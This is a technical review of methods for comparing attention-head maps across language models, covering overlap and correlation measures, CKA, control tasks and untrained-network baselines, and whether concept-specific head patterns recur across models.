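Two sets of 100 heads that share 45 have a Jaccard index of 45/155, or 0.29. The index doesn't depend on how informative the heads in each set are, and a head ranked 101st counts the same as one ranked last. It also requires a common numbering of heads, so it is suitable for comparing two concepts in one model, or a model before and after tuning, but not two independently trained models.

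For depth profiles the usual choice is Pearson's correlation. If $a_d$ and $b_d$ are the average accuracies of two models at relative depth $d$, it is

$$\rho = \frac{\sum_d (a_d - \bar a)(b_d - \bar b)}{\sqrt{\sum_d (a_d - \bar a)^2 \, \sum_d (b_d - \bar b)^2}}$$

If two models have different numbers of layers, one first has to interpolate their profiles to the same depths. The correlation doesn't depend on the overall level of accuracy or the size of the swings, so a profile that rises from 50% to 54% can correlate perfectly with one that rises from 50% to 90%. It is also unreliable for flat profiles. Two models whose accuracy stays near 52% throughout look alike on a plot, but their correlation can be close to zero because the remaining variation is only noise. Like the profiles themselves, the correlation leaves out how accuracy varies within a layer.

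To compare heads without relying on their numbers, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, use a best-match score. They run the same prompts through several models of one design with different training seeds. For head $i$ of model $m$ and head $j$ of model $n$, they write each head's attention weights on a prompt as one long vector and take the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way. They average the cosine over all prompts, which gives $\bar s_{ij}^{(m,n)}$, and keep the best match among the heads in the same layer of model $n$. The score of head $i$ is the average of these best matches over the other $N-1$ models:

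$$S_i^{(m)} = \frac{1}{N-1} \sum_{n \neq m} \max_{j} \; \bar s_{ij}^{(m,n)}$$

Reordering a layer's heads leaves the maximum unchanged. However, the measure compares only where heads read, not what they write, so two heads with identical attention but different value and output matrices get a perfect score. Several heads in one model can also have the same best match in the other. The attention matrices must be the same size, which is a problem for models that tokenize text differently. *LEMON* similarly notes that a token's index has no shared meaning across tokenizers.

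The baseline for these cosines is above zero, because the first token can attend only to itself and every head therefore gives it a weight of 1. A head that spreads its attention evenly over all available tokens and one that attends only to the current token are about as different as two simple heads can be, but their cosine is 0.54 on a ten-token prompt and 0.30 on a 50-token prompt. Scores would therefore tend to fall with prompt length, as Bali and colleagues observed, even without any change in how well the heads correspond.

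A larger pool of candidates also raises the score. Suppose the similarities between unrelated heads average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1. The best of 8 independent candidates then scores about 0.64 on average, and the best of 64 about 0.73. Bali's team found slightly higher scores when they allowed matches from any layer, and they attributed the rise to the larger pool. Any comparison between a model with 32 heads per layer and one with 64 would need a correction for this.

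Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares whole sets of activations. Record the vectors that two models produce for the same $n$ inputs, put them in the rows of matrices $X$ and $Y$, and subtract the average from each column. In its linear form,

$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert X^\top Y \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X \rVert_F \, \lVert Y^\top Y \rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The result is 1 if the two models arrange the inputs in the same way relative to one another, up to rotation and overall scale. The vectors can have different lengths, so CKA works for models of different sizes.

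Bali and colleagues warn that CKA can mislead when comparing seeds. For example, suppose one model's vectors have two coordinates, where the first is +10 for long messages and −10 for short ones, and the second is +1 for urgent messages and −1 for the rest. Another model has the same first coordinate, but its second is always 0. If length and urgency are unrelated, the CKA of the two models is 0.99995, although a probe for urgency would score 100% on the first and 50% on the second. CKA depends mostly on the directions in which activations vary most, which may not include the concept's direction.

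CKA is also sensitive to the coordinate changes described above. Rotations don't change it, but $M$ can be any invertible matrix, including one that stretches some directions. The mixtures $r$ of two heads that do exactly the same thing can therefore have a CKA below 1. Comparing the outputs $W_O r$ is safer because $M$ does not affect them.

### How much overlap to expect by chance

Suppose we pick the 100 best heads for belief and the 100 best for intention in Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 1,024 heads. If both sets were random, each head in the first would have a 100 in 1,024 chance of being in the second, and the expected overlap would be

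$$\frac{100 \times 100}{1024} \approx 9.8$$

with a standard deviation of 2.8. An overlap of 45 would then be more than twelve standard deviations too high.

But informative heads are not spread evenly. Chen and colleagues found most concepts easiest to distinguish in layers 10 to 16 of this model. These seven layers contain 224 heads. If both sets came entirely from them, but at random, the expected overlap would be

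$$\frac{100 \times 100}{224} \approx 44.6$$

with a standard deviation of 3.7. The overlap of 45 that looked so striking would be an ordinary result. It would show that both concepts are readable in the middle layers, which the depth profiles already show, and nothing about particular heads.

The general version of the calculation uses the number of selected heads in each layer. If the two sets have $a_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ heads in layer $\ell$, and each layer has $H$ heads, the expected overlap is

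$$\sum_{\ell} \frac{a_\ell\, b_\ell}{H}$$

Shuffling the head numbers within each layer many times, and counting the overlap each time, also gives the range of overlap expected by chance. Shuffling keeps the depth profile and removes everything else, so any overlap beyond that range must come from individual heads.

The same formula shows why top-head overlap is useless for comparing two models of the same design trained from different seeds. Head numbering within a layer is arbitrary, so the expected overlap is exactly this chance level, however similar the models are. Two models with functionally identical heads in every layer would share only about 45 of their top 100 positions if those top heads were spread evenly over seven layers, so a low overlap between seeds is not evidence that the models differ.

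### Different concepts can have the same profile

Depth profiles avoid the numbering problem but have their own weakness. The table gives invented average percentage accuracies for two concepts in two models.

| Relative depth | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, belief | 52 | 64 | 72 | 62 | 55 |
| Model A, intention | 52 | 60 | 68 | 66 | 59 |
| Model B, belief | 54 | 68 | 76 | 60 | 54 |
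| Model B, intention | 52 | 65 | 74 | 63 | 56 |

Profiles for different concepts can match more closely across models than profiles for the same concept. Belief in model A and intention in model B have a correlation of 0.9993, compared with 0.97 for the two belief profiles and 0.87 for the two intention profiles. The remaining pair, intention in A and belief in B, has a correlation of 0.71. All four profiles start low, peak at 0.6 and decline, and this common shape accounts for most of the agreement. Someone who plotted only the same-concept pairs could mistake it for a similarity specific to each concept.

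The same could be true of the four real models, since nine of the ten concepts have high accuracy in the middle layers. A high correlation between two models' belief profiles would be evidence of a pattern specific to belief only if it exceeded the correlations between one model's belief profile and the other model's profiles for the remaining concepts.

To remove the common shape, we subtract each model's average profile over all concepts. In the example, the average for model A is 52, 62, 70, 64 and 57, and for model B it is 53, 66.5, 75, 61.5 and 55. The remainders for belief are:

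| Relative depth | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, belief minus average | 0 | +2 | +2 | −2 | −2 |
| Model B, belief minus average | +1 | +1.5 | +1 | −1.5 | −1 |

The correlation between the two models is 0.93. In both models, belief is easier to read than average before the late layers, and intention is easier to read than average in the late layers. This similarity is specific to the concepts, but it is not visible in the raw curves.

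With two concepts, a model's remainders are exact negatives of each other, so the correlation between different concepts must be −0.93. With ten concepts the effect is much weaker, but a model's remainders are still slightly negatively correlated on average. The right baseline is therefore the correlation obtained with shuffled concept names, rather than zero.

The test for ten concepts would subtract each model's average profile from its concept profiles, correlate every remainder in one model with every remainder in the other, and find the one-to-one pairing of concepts with the highest total correlation. The score would be the number of concepts paired with themselves. If the profiles contained nothing specific to the concepts, the pairing would be random, with one correct match expected on average. Three or more would occur about 8% of the time and four or more about 2%, so four correct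 matches would be reasonable evidence that something about each concept recurs between these two models.

Chen and colleagues could run this test on data they already have, without training anything new. Four models give six pairs, but the pairs aren't independent because each model appears in three of them. Sequential planning should be easy to match across models because it is the only concept with a flat profile, and subtracting the average from a flat profile leaves a deep valley in the middle. Belief and self reflection might be hard to tell apart because they use such similar questions about the same conversations.

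Two models' profiles may match because of the wording and format of the questions, so passing the test would not show that the *concept* recurs. Telling the two explanations apart would take at least two unrelated datasets per concept, with each model tested on a different one.

Gidi and colleagues found that the grids of causal effects were much more similar between two languages that both change the verb to fit the subject than between one such language and one that doesn't, such as Swedish or Chinese. If the grids had reflected only which heads matter for any prompt about verbs, the type of language should have made little difference. English allows a closer comparison because it changes the verb only in the third person singular ("she speaks"). In all six models, its grids were more similar to those of the conjugating languages on contrasts that involve this form than on other contrasts.

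The study's follow-up on what the heads do is less convincing. For heads that rank among the top 20 in both languages, it measured how much attention goes to the pronoun, to the infinitive and to everything else, and found an average similarity between languages of about 0.93. But most attention goes to "everything else" in all the languages. In conjugating languages, the top heads give on average 0.29 of their attention to the pronoun and 0.69 to everything else, compared with 0.18 and 0.76 in the other languages. The study presents these two groups as clearly different, yet the cosine between their average profiles is 0.985. If the 0.93 is also a cosine, it is weak evidence that the heads behave alike across languages, and the study would need to compare it with the similarity between unrelated heads.

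The choice of measure also affected how strong the sharing looked. Gidi's team found that correlation and cosine gave the clearest results. Spearman correlation, which uses ranks instead of values, was noisier, and the Jaccard index for the top 20 heads missed differences of degree. Spearman's noisiness makes sense if most heads have effects near zero, since their ranks are then mostly noise. But choosing the measure that most clearly separates strong from weak overlap tends to make finding such a separation more likely.

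### Control tasks

The comparisons so far use raw probe accuracy, which depends on both the model's activations and the probe's ability to learn. Two models can therefore have similar profiles because the same probe memorises the same data in both. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced a way to measure this memorisation.

They studied ELMo, a language model that predates most transformers, with probes that predict each word's part of speech from 45 categories. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random category and kept it fixed. If "dog" gets the category for adverbs, it has that label in every sentence, including those in the test set. Grammar is no help with such labels, so a probe can learn them only by recognising individual words and memorising the label of each. The difference between the two accuracies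 is the probe's selectivity:

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. The two probes were about equally accurate on the real task, but the more flexible one could have achieved nearly the same result by memorising words. This is one reason to prefer linear probes, although their control accuracy of 71.2% shows that they also memorise a good deal.

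The correction can change which layer looks best, so a depth profile of selectivity could peak at a different layer from a depth profile of accuracy. Linear probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate than those on the second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 points against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that a word's identity is easier to read from the first layer, which helps the probe there.

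*Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises an objection to this use of control tasks. Its method, which extracts linguistic properties by prompting a model, scored 74.48% on a part-of-speech control task, only 19.80 points below its score on the real task. Judged by this gap, called selectivity, it was the worst of the probes compared, but another test in the same paper had indicated the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that activations can't contain the information needed for a random task. Activations contain the identity of the word, and a probe that is good at extracting information will extract that too. Low selectivity may therefore reflect what the activations contain as much as it reflects the probe.

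*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, still presents selectivity as the baseline for judging probes. Selectivity is only useful if the random labels are tied to something that appears in both the training and the test data. If each message occurs only once and gets its own random label, memorising the training labels doesn't help on the test set, so any probe will score about 50% on the control. Subtracting that score is then no more informative than comparing the probe with guessing.

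*Reasoning Theater* (2026) has a control that may have this problem. Its probes predict the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1's final answers to multiple-choice questions, and the better type reaches 87.98% accuracy. Probes trained on random labels did no better than chance, which the paper takes as evidence that the real probes read out information rather than compute the answer themselves. But if the random labels were drawn independently for each question, even a probe that could memorise a lot would do no better than chance.

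*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses labels that correlate with a recurring feature, a state's position in a chain of reasoning. Its probes predict whether copying an internal state from the chain into another run will succeed. Early states succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control gives all states at the same position a single random label, which a probe can learn only by recognising positions. Another shuffles the real labels among the states at each position, which tests whether the probe distinguishes success from failure beyond what position predicts.

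All 50 probes in the main analysis beat the shuffled control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B. AUROC is the probability that a random positive example gets a higher score than a random negative one.

The ten concepts would need controls of this second kind. For known knowns, one could give each answer name a random label that stays the same across all rewordings of a question. Accuracy above chance would then show how much the probe gains from recognising names such as "Dhanush". If this control accuracy also rose in the middle layers of all four models, part of the recurring profile would reflect how easily the probe can read names.

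### Untrained networks

A control task, which changes the labels but not the model, can be complemented by a check that keeps the labels and replaces the trained model with one that has the same architecture but random weights. This untrained network has learned nothing about belief or deception, so whatever a probe finds in it must come from the input text and the architecture.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability research should make this comparison routinely. The title refers to a 2009 neuroscience study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Using standard statistics of the time, they found "brain activity" related to the people's emotions because they had not corrected for testing many locations at once. Head maps carry a similar risk, as the earlier calculation of lucky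 scores among 1,024 heads showed. But correcting for many tests does not remove the more serious problem with language models, which is that random networks really do transmit information about their input.

The proposed test trains the same probe on $B$ random versions of the model and counts how many score at least as high as the trained one:

$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T_{\text{trained}}\}}{B + 1}$$

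Here $T$ is the probe's accuracy or another score. With 20 random versions, the smallest possible p-value is 0.048, just under the usual threshold of 0.05, and with 100 it is 0.0099. The test needs new random weights and new probes, but no new training of the language model.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies the test to three tasks, each time with 100 random versions:

- For the sentiment of film reviews, probes on every layer of the trained model BERT were far better than guessing. None was distinguishable from the random versions, although the later layers showed an upward trend.
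- For parts of speech, accuracy in BERT peaked in the middle layers, and only these middle layers remained significantly above the random versions.
- For the latitude and longitude of places in Pythia-160m, the researchers kept the trained word vectors and randomised only the layers after them. The word vectors alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in location ($R^2 \approx 0.45$), and after all the random layers about 38% remained. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, by a statistically clear margin in the final layers.

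A trained layer can contain the information even if it doesn't beat a random network. Words like "awful" indicate a review's sentiment before any layer has processed them, and random layers pass this on. The comparison measures what training has added. The part-of-speech result is encouraging for claims about depth, since the peak in the middle layers survived the stricter baseline, but the advantage of those layers was much smaller than it had appeared in a comparison with guessing.

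The three tasks used whole layers, and two of them averaged over the tokens of a text, whereas Chen and colleagues probed single heads at the last token. The difference may be smaller than it seems, because the queries and keys in an untrained network are usually small random vectors. A head then spreads its attention almost evenly, and its output at the last token is close to an average over the whole prompt. Such a head might detect the word "not" in "I do not know", which is enough to solve the known-unknowns task.

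Untrained versions of the four models would also directly test the explanation from Chen's team that the patterns recur because the models share an architecture and process the same dataset. Both stay the same when the weights are random. If the untrained models also showed accuracy rising in the middle layers and the same differences between concepts, architecture and data would be enough to explain the patterns. If accuracy instead stayed flat across layers or declined steadily from the first layer, the recurring shape would have to come from training.

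Random networks have also caused problems for sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that learn to rebuild a model's activations from a few active features at a time. Researchers often evaluate these features by having a language model describe what activates each one, then checking whether the description predicts where it is active. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied this test to Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Features from randomised models often scored about as well as features from trained ones, and the gap narrowed as model size increased. When the researchers gave each occurrence of a token a new random input vector, the scores fell to near chance, so the random models' high scores depended on consistent information about which token was which.

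Heap and colleagues also measured how widely a feature's activity is spread over different tokens, and this did distinguish trained models from random ones. In trained models, the spread increased in later layers, as one would expect if features become more abstract. In random models, most features responded to only one or a few tokens at every depth.

*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looks for interpretable features in the raw dimensions of a model's activations, and its main score is higher on average in trained models than in random ones. On this score, where 0.5 is chance, trained Qwen 3.5-4B averages 0.801 and a random version averages 0.608. The corresponding averages are 0.763 and 0.603 for Gemma 3-4B, and 0.844 and 0.679 for Mistral 7B. The random version therefore has 36% of the trained model's apparent advantage over chance in Qwen, 39% in Gemma and 52% in Mistral. None of 175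 features reached the threshold of 0.75 in random Qwen or Gemma, but 11 did in random Mistral, which the paper suggests may be due to Mistral's smaller vocabulary.

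## Do other probing studies find the same?

Other researchers have also found heads that carry information about a concept in every model they examined, often around the middle layers. There is much less evidence for the stronger claim that each concept has its own pattern that recurs across models. Most of these studies search each model separately and don't measure how similar the resulting maps are. Several also define a "head for a concept" differently from Chen and colleagues, which affects what their maps can show.

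### Different ways to score a head

Two studies of belief stay close to the original method. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) trained a probe on every head of Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B in three tasks. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) did the same for multimodal models such as LLaVA-Next-Video, which answers questions about videos. Both used separate labels for a character's beliefs and those of an all-knowing observer. These labels fit the concept of belief better than labels for correct and incorrect answers do.

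In *Probing and Boosting Large Language Models Capabilities via Attention Heads*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) looked for the heads in Llama3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B that best predict five capabilities, including mathematical reasoning and reading comprehension. They identified the capabilities with over 70% accuracy and used the results to choose training data, which improved test scores by 1 to 1.5 points over an existing selection method. The patterns of predictive heads were therefore useful, but they could be useful in both models without being similar.

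Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Mirrors*, trained a single classifier on all heads at once. They had GPT-4o break reasoning questions into smaller steps and label each step with one of eight functions, such as retrieving information from the prompt, recalling knowledge or calculating. After human checks, 3,402 steps remained. Six models from the Llama, Qwen and Yi families answered them, and the researchers averaged each head's output over the five most important tokens of each answer. The classifier then predicted the function from these averages. The importance of head $j$ for function $c$ is

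$$I_j^{(c)} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial \hat y_c}{\partial x_j} \cdot x_j\right]$$

where $x_j$ is the head's averaged output, $\hat y_c$ is the classifier's score for the function, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the data. A head is important if the score reacts strongly to it and its output is large. When several heads carry the same information, separate probes give all of them high scores, but a joint classifier can divide the credit among them in many ways. A map with few bright cells may therefore owe something to the method.

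Two further studies compare a head's output with vectors for a concept. *From Concepts to Components* (Su, Kempe and Ullrich, 2025) takes the cosine between the output and a concept vector, averages it over prompts that express the concept, and keeps the five or ten heads with the highest averages. *Head Pursuit* (Basile, Maiorca and colleagues, 2025) uses the vectors with which the model scores possible next words. It measures how much of the variation in a head's output can be explained by a combination of the vectors for the concept's words, such as country names. Mistral-7B is the only model it tests on text tasks, and its other models answer questions about images.

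These scores can disagree with a probe. Suppose a head marks urgent messages with a signal that later layers use but doesn't resemble the vector for "urgent" or any similar word. A probe would score close to 100% on this head, while Basile et al.'s method would rank it near the bottom.

Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, look mainly at a head's weights. They find the concept's direction in the residual stream just before a layer's attention part ($c_\text{in}$) and just after it ($c_\text{out}$), and compute two numbers for each head:

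$$\hat\gamma = \frac{q(c_\text{in}) \cdot k(c_\text{in})}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad \hat\lambda = c_\text{out} \cdot (W_O W_V\, c_\text{in})$$

Here $q$ and $k$ are the query and key that the head computes from the direction, and $d$ is their length. If $\hat\gamma$ is positive, tokens that express anger attend more to other tokens that express anger. If $\hat\lambda$ is positive, the head adds more of the anger direction to the current token when the tokens it reads express anger.

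Some heads might do this for almost any direction, so Goldberg and colleagues compared each head's two values with those for 5,000 random directions that had similar statistics, and required both to be unusually high. Their text data include 14 emotions in 5,427 Reddit comments, nine topics in 2,232 software reviews, and counterclaims and rebuttals in 8,868 student essays. Of their three models, only Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct generates text. Qwen3-Embedding-4B turns text into vectors, and CLIP ViT-L/14 processes images.

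### At what depth are the heads?

The middle layers recur across studies. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, Su and colleagues found most of their ten safety heads between layers 11 and 18 of 32. This range overlaps with layers 10 to 16, where Chen's team could best distinguish most concepts in Llama3.1-8B-Instruct. Su's team also drew safety maps for Qwen-7B-Chat and Gemma-7B-IT, but did not calculate how similar the three maps are.

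For belief, the studies report similar results in the early layers but different results in the late ones. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* reports informative heads from the middle to the final layers of LLaVA-Next-Video, and none in the initial layers. In the four models Chen's team studied, accuracy for belief was low in the late layers too. The models, questions or choice of labels could explain this difference, since all three vary between the studies. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* used the same questions and labels for its two models and still found that accuracy varied between models as well as between tasks. Linear probes could decode beliefs in both models, with a bias towards the observer's beliefs.

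Scores based on the model's vocabulary pick out heads in later layers. The heads that Basile and colleagues present as examples for politics, nationalities, months and numbers are in layers 18, 24, 25 and 30 of Mistral-7B, which has 32 layers. The method should produce this pattern, because the residual stream only has to resemble the next word's vector by the end of the network. Goldberg and colleagues used a score based on weights and found the most heads in the early to middle layers and fewer towards the end.

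Su's team found five heads for French in Gemma-2-2B-IT, all in layer 16 or above, out of 26 layers. The team connects this to earlier evidence that multilingual models work in something like English first and translate in the last layers.

The depth at which a study finds a concept therefore depends on the scoring method as well as on the concept. If one study finds a concept in the middle layers of Llama and another finds it in the late layers of Mistral, the scoring methods may account for the whole difference.

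Ma and colleagues used the same method on all six models, so their maps are a better basis for comparison. In Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, retrieval heads cluster in the middle layers and maths heads are more frequent in higher ones. For concept-specific patterns to recur, differences like this between concepts would have to appear in other models too. The team says that sparse maps like this one are consistent across architectures and sizes, but the evidence is a set of heatmaps that readers must compare by eye.

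Another, simpler explanation for the maths heads is that the classifier could be recognising maths steps by their digits. Answers to calculation steps consist mostly of numbers, and the classifier uses head outputs at the answer's most important tokens. Late heads that help to write digits would then look important for mathematics.

### How many heads does a concept have?

All of these studies find relatively few heads per concept, but the number depends heavily on the cutoff the researchers choose. Different cutoffs can make the same concept look unusually concentrated or unusually spread out in the same model. In Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, 66 of the 1,024 heads (6.45%) exceed Ma's fixed importance threshold for retrieval and 35 (3.42%) exceed it for inference, the fewest of all eight functions. But Ma's team also counted heads up to the point where the sorted importance curve bends, and by that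 rule inference has 139 heads, more than twice as many as mathematical calculation, which has 59.

The second rule gives similar shares of heads in two models. In Llama3.2-3B-Instruct, 35 of the 672 heads (5.2%) count for calculation and 98 (14.6%) for inference, compared with 5.8% and 13.6% in the 8B model. This is one of the few cases where figures for named concepts agree across models. However, Meta made the 3B model by pruning the 8B one and training it further, so the similarity may be inherited.

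Goldberg and colleagues report at least one aligned head for every concept in every model, with a median of six and a maximum of nine. Their test considered only the best head at each sampled depth. They sampled six depths in CLIP, eight in each of the two text models and nine in Llama when it processed images, so no concept could have scored more than nine. A median of six means that a typical concept has an aligned head at six of the sampled depths, but it doesn't show how many aligned heads the model has in total.

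The text models had somewhat fewer aligned heads than the vision models, and the number varied more between concepts. Still, the finding that every concept has an aligned head is among the better-supported claims in this literature, because Goldberg's team corrected for picking the best of many heads and for testing many concepts and depths.

The often-quoted figure of 1% from *Head Pursuit* refers to the share of heads that Basile's team changed in an intervention. They changed 8, 16 or 32 heads at a time, and eight heads are 0.8% of the total in Mistral-7B. Changing so few was enough to affect the output, but that doesn't mean that 1% of heads carry the concept. Su and colleagues chose five or ten heads because there was a visible gap in the sorted scores after them.

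### Are the heads in the same positions?

Only Su and colleagues compare the exact positions of heads, and only between two versions of one model. They found the five best heads for each of "dog", "San Francisco", "yelling" and "French" in Gemma-2-2B, before and after instruction tuning, using about 100 prompts per concept. Of these 20 heads, 19 were the same in both versions, and the exception was one head for "yelling". Two random sets of five from the model's 208 heads would share 0.12 heads on average, so chance can't explain this overlap.

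Su's team takes the result as support for the "superficial alignment hypothesis", the idea that a model learns almost all of its knowledge and abilities before tuning. The four concepts are an easy case for this hypothesis, because developers don't tune models to change what they know about dogs or San Francisco. Refusal of harmful requests would be a harder case, because tuning is meant to change it, but the team mapped safety only in tuned models.

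### Does removing the heads have the same effect?

Ma and colleagues reduced the output of each function's heads almost to zero and counted how many of the model's answers stayed close to the original ones. They compared this with the removal of equally many random heads. For retrieval, the result recurs in all six models:

| Model | Answers unchanged, random heads removed | Answers unchanged, retrieval heads removed |
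|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B | 85% | 8% |
| Llama3.2-3B | 86% | 17% |
| Qwen3-8B | 75% | 38% |
| Qwen3-4B | 85% | 65% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 79% | 22% |
| Yi-1.5-6B | 69% | 15% |

The effect is large in the Llama and Yi models and much smaller in Qwen3-4B.

For mathematical calculation, the results differ between models. Removing the maths heads changed more answers than removing random heads did in Llama3.1-8B (by 17 percentage points), Yi-1.5-9B (19) and Qwen3-8B (7). There was no difference in Yi-1.5-6B. In Llama3.2-3B, 80% of answers stayed the same when the maths heads were removed, compared with 70% when random heads were removed. The two Llama models have almost the same share of maths heads by Ma's count, but by this test those heads matter only in the 8B model.

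Ma's team describes the damage from removing random heads as marginal in all models, which is true for retrieval but not for every task. With random heads removed, only 36% of Yi-1.5-9B's calculation answers and 20% of Qwen3-8B's logical reasoning answers stayed the same. The random sets had the same number of heads as the sets they were compared with, but apparently weren't drawn from the same layers. Some of the large effect of removing retrieval heads could therefore come from damage to the middle layers, where those heads cluster.

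Basile and colleagues did match the layers, and repeated the control with ten random sets. When they reversed the sign of the 32 heads in Mistral-7B that they had linked to toxic words, the number of toxic outputs fell to 66% of the original on one set of prompts and 49% on another. With random heads, the figures were 113% and 95%. They report similar trends for image classification in two sizes of LLaVA-NeXT, Gemma3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. But their text results come from only one model, so the toxicity result can't show whether the pattern recurs across models.

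Two independent studies suggest that a limited set of heads has much of the control over the output language. When Su and colleagues reversed the five French heads in Gemma-2-2B-IT and asked it 3,188 questions in French, the share of answers in French fell from 85.35% to 1.66%. *Focusing on Language* (2025) scored heads by their importance for each language in Aya-23-8B and other multilingual models, and found language-specific heads that help to keep the output in the intended language. The two studies chose the heads in different ways and don't compare their locations.

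Han et al. (2025), in *Heads up! Large Language Models Can Perform Tasks Without Your Instruction*, found groups of heads in various models that are crucial for a particular task. Switching off heads outside the group sometimes improved performance. A task such as translation is not a concept in the sense used here, but the finding is consistent with small groups of heads being influential in many models.

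Goldberg and colleagues removed heads in order of their alignment with a concept and measured how far the most strongly activated tokens still stood out from typical ones. In 80 of 83 combinations of concept and model, this shrank the gap more than removing heads in random order did. The three exceptions were all in CLIP, so the effect held for all 25 combinations involving emotions in text. This agreement is partly expected, because they selected the heads whose weights write along the concept's direction and then measured the effect along that same direction, directly after the attention part of the layer. The test does not show whether removing the heads changes the model's output.

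### Are maps for the same concept more alike than maps for different concepts?

None of these studies seems to compare models in this way, although the claim made by Chen's team depends on such a comparison. The closest published comparisons are within a single model.

Basile and colleagues selected the 16 best heads in LLaVA for each of six image collections and calculated the Jaccard index for every pair of collections. Collections with related content shared more heads. The heads for handwritten digits overlapped substantially with those for photographed digits, as did the heads for satellite and aerial images. The heads chosen for digits also mattered for recognising traffic signs, many of which show numbers. But the method selects heads using a list of words, here the class names. Both digit collections have the same ten classes and therefore the same word list, which alone makes overlap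 likely.

Ma and colleagues tested whether the heads for one function also affect another. In Qwen3-8B, the recall and retrieval heads were fairly distinct. Removing the recall heads left 30% of knowledge-recall answers intact, while removing the retrieval heads left 58%. In Llama3.1-8B the order was reversed, with 38% intact without the recall heads and 33% without the retrieval heads, although the recall heads still mattered more by a second measure of answer quality. When the team plotted the heads by their importance for the eight functions, maths heads formed a separate cluster in Llama and Qwen but were next to the reasoning heads in Yi. Both results suggest that the boundaries between concepts vary across models.

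Goldberg's comparison with 5,000 random directions shows that a head responds more strongly to the direction for anger than to an arbitrary one, but the same head might respond just as strongly to annoyance or disapproval, which are also among the 14 emotions. The contrast for Su's reasoning heads is even weaker, because the concept vector is the average activation over 100 maths problems, with nothing subtracted. It therefore also contains whatever these prompts have in common with any other prompt, so the heads closest to it need not be specific to reasoning.

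The data for a proper test may already exist. Ma's team has importance scores for eight functions in six models, which form 15 pairs, 12 of them across families. One could add up the scores in each layer to get depth profiles, then apply the pairing test proposed earlier for the ten concepts. A correct pairing between Llama and Yi would be much stronger evidence than one between the two related Llama models.

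### The results compared

The table sorts the main findings by the four meanings of "the same pattern".

| Meaning | What recurred | What differed | How the researchers judged it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same positions | Su and colleagues: 19 of 20 top heads, before and after tuning of one model | One head for "yelling" | Exact match of head numbers |
| Same roles | Goldberg and colleagues: for each concept, at least one head that reads and writes it in every model | Fewer such heads in text models, with more variation | Test against random directions |
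| Same depth profile | Ma and colleagues: sparse maps with a layered structure in six models | Late layers for belief, between studies | By eye |
| Same causal part | Ma and colleagues: removing retrieval heads changes more answers than removing random heads in six models | Maths heads matter in some models only | Comparison with equally many random heads |

The depth-profile row corresponds to the claim by Chen's team, and it is the only row in which nobody calculated a similarity or ran a test. The findings in the other rows are better supported but concern different things. For example, models can each have at least one suitable head and still have very different depth profiles.

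### Which models and concepts do the maps cover?

The newest models with maps of this kind are well over a year old. Ma's team used Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, which Alibaba released in April 2025, and Goldberg's team used Qwen3-Embedding-4B, released that June. The later studies also concentrate on small models. The largest one named above has 13 billion parameters and works with images. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model that Chen's team probed, released in July 2024, is still the largest in the comparison, so no second study confirms that the patterns extend to that size.

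Coverage of concepts is also uneven. Belief is the only one of Chen's ten concepts that other researchers have mapped under the same name in the studies covered here. Political perspective is another candidate, since *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* (2026) cites probing work in which it corresponds to roughly linear directions in a model's activations. A linear probe should be able to read such a direction, but the direction may not appear at the same depth in different models. Deception may be the concept that people who build safety probes care about most, but none of the studies above offers a second map of it to compare with the one based on common misconceptions.

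## Does a head keep its role when a model is retrained or fine-tuned?

A head usually keeps its role when developers train an existing model further, but not when they train the same design again from new random weights. Retraining is the cleaner test of whether a pattern recurs because only the random seed changes. Models from different developers also differ in data, size and layout, so if two runs of one design lack matching heads, Llama and Mistral are unlikely to have them either.

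### Many runs of the same design

Bali and colleagues tested retraining on 26 small model designs, using the best-match score, which compares attention patterns without relying on head numbers. Twenty-four of the designs vary in the number of layers (two, four or eight), the number of heads per layer (8 or 16), whether they have feed-forward parts, and the training algorithm. The other two are versions of GPT-2 small, with 12 layers and 124 million parameters. The team trained each of the 24 smaller designs 50 times and each GPT-2 version five times. They then scored the heads from one run of each design against the heads from its other runs.

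In an eight-layer model, the average score was 1.0 in the first layer, fell to about 0.70 in the fifth, and rose again towards the last layer. In the designs with 8 or 12 layers, the least stable layer was at a relative depth of 0.4 to 0.8. The gap between the most and least stable layers widened as models got deeper. When the team allowed matches from any layer, most heads still matched best with a head at a similar depth, though matches for middle-layer heads were more scattered.

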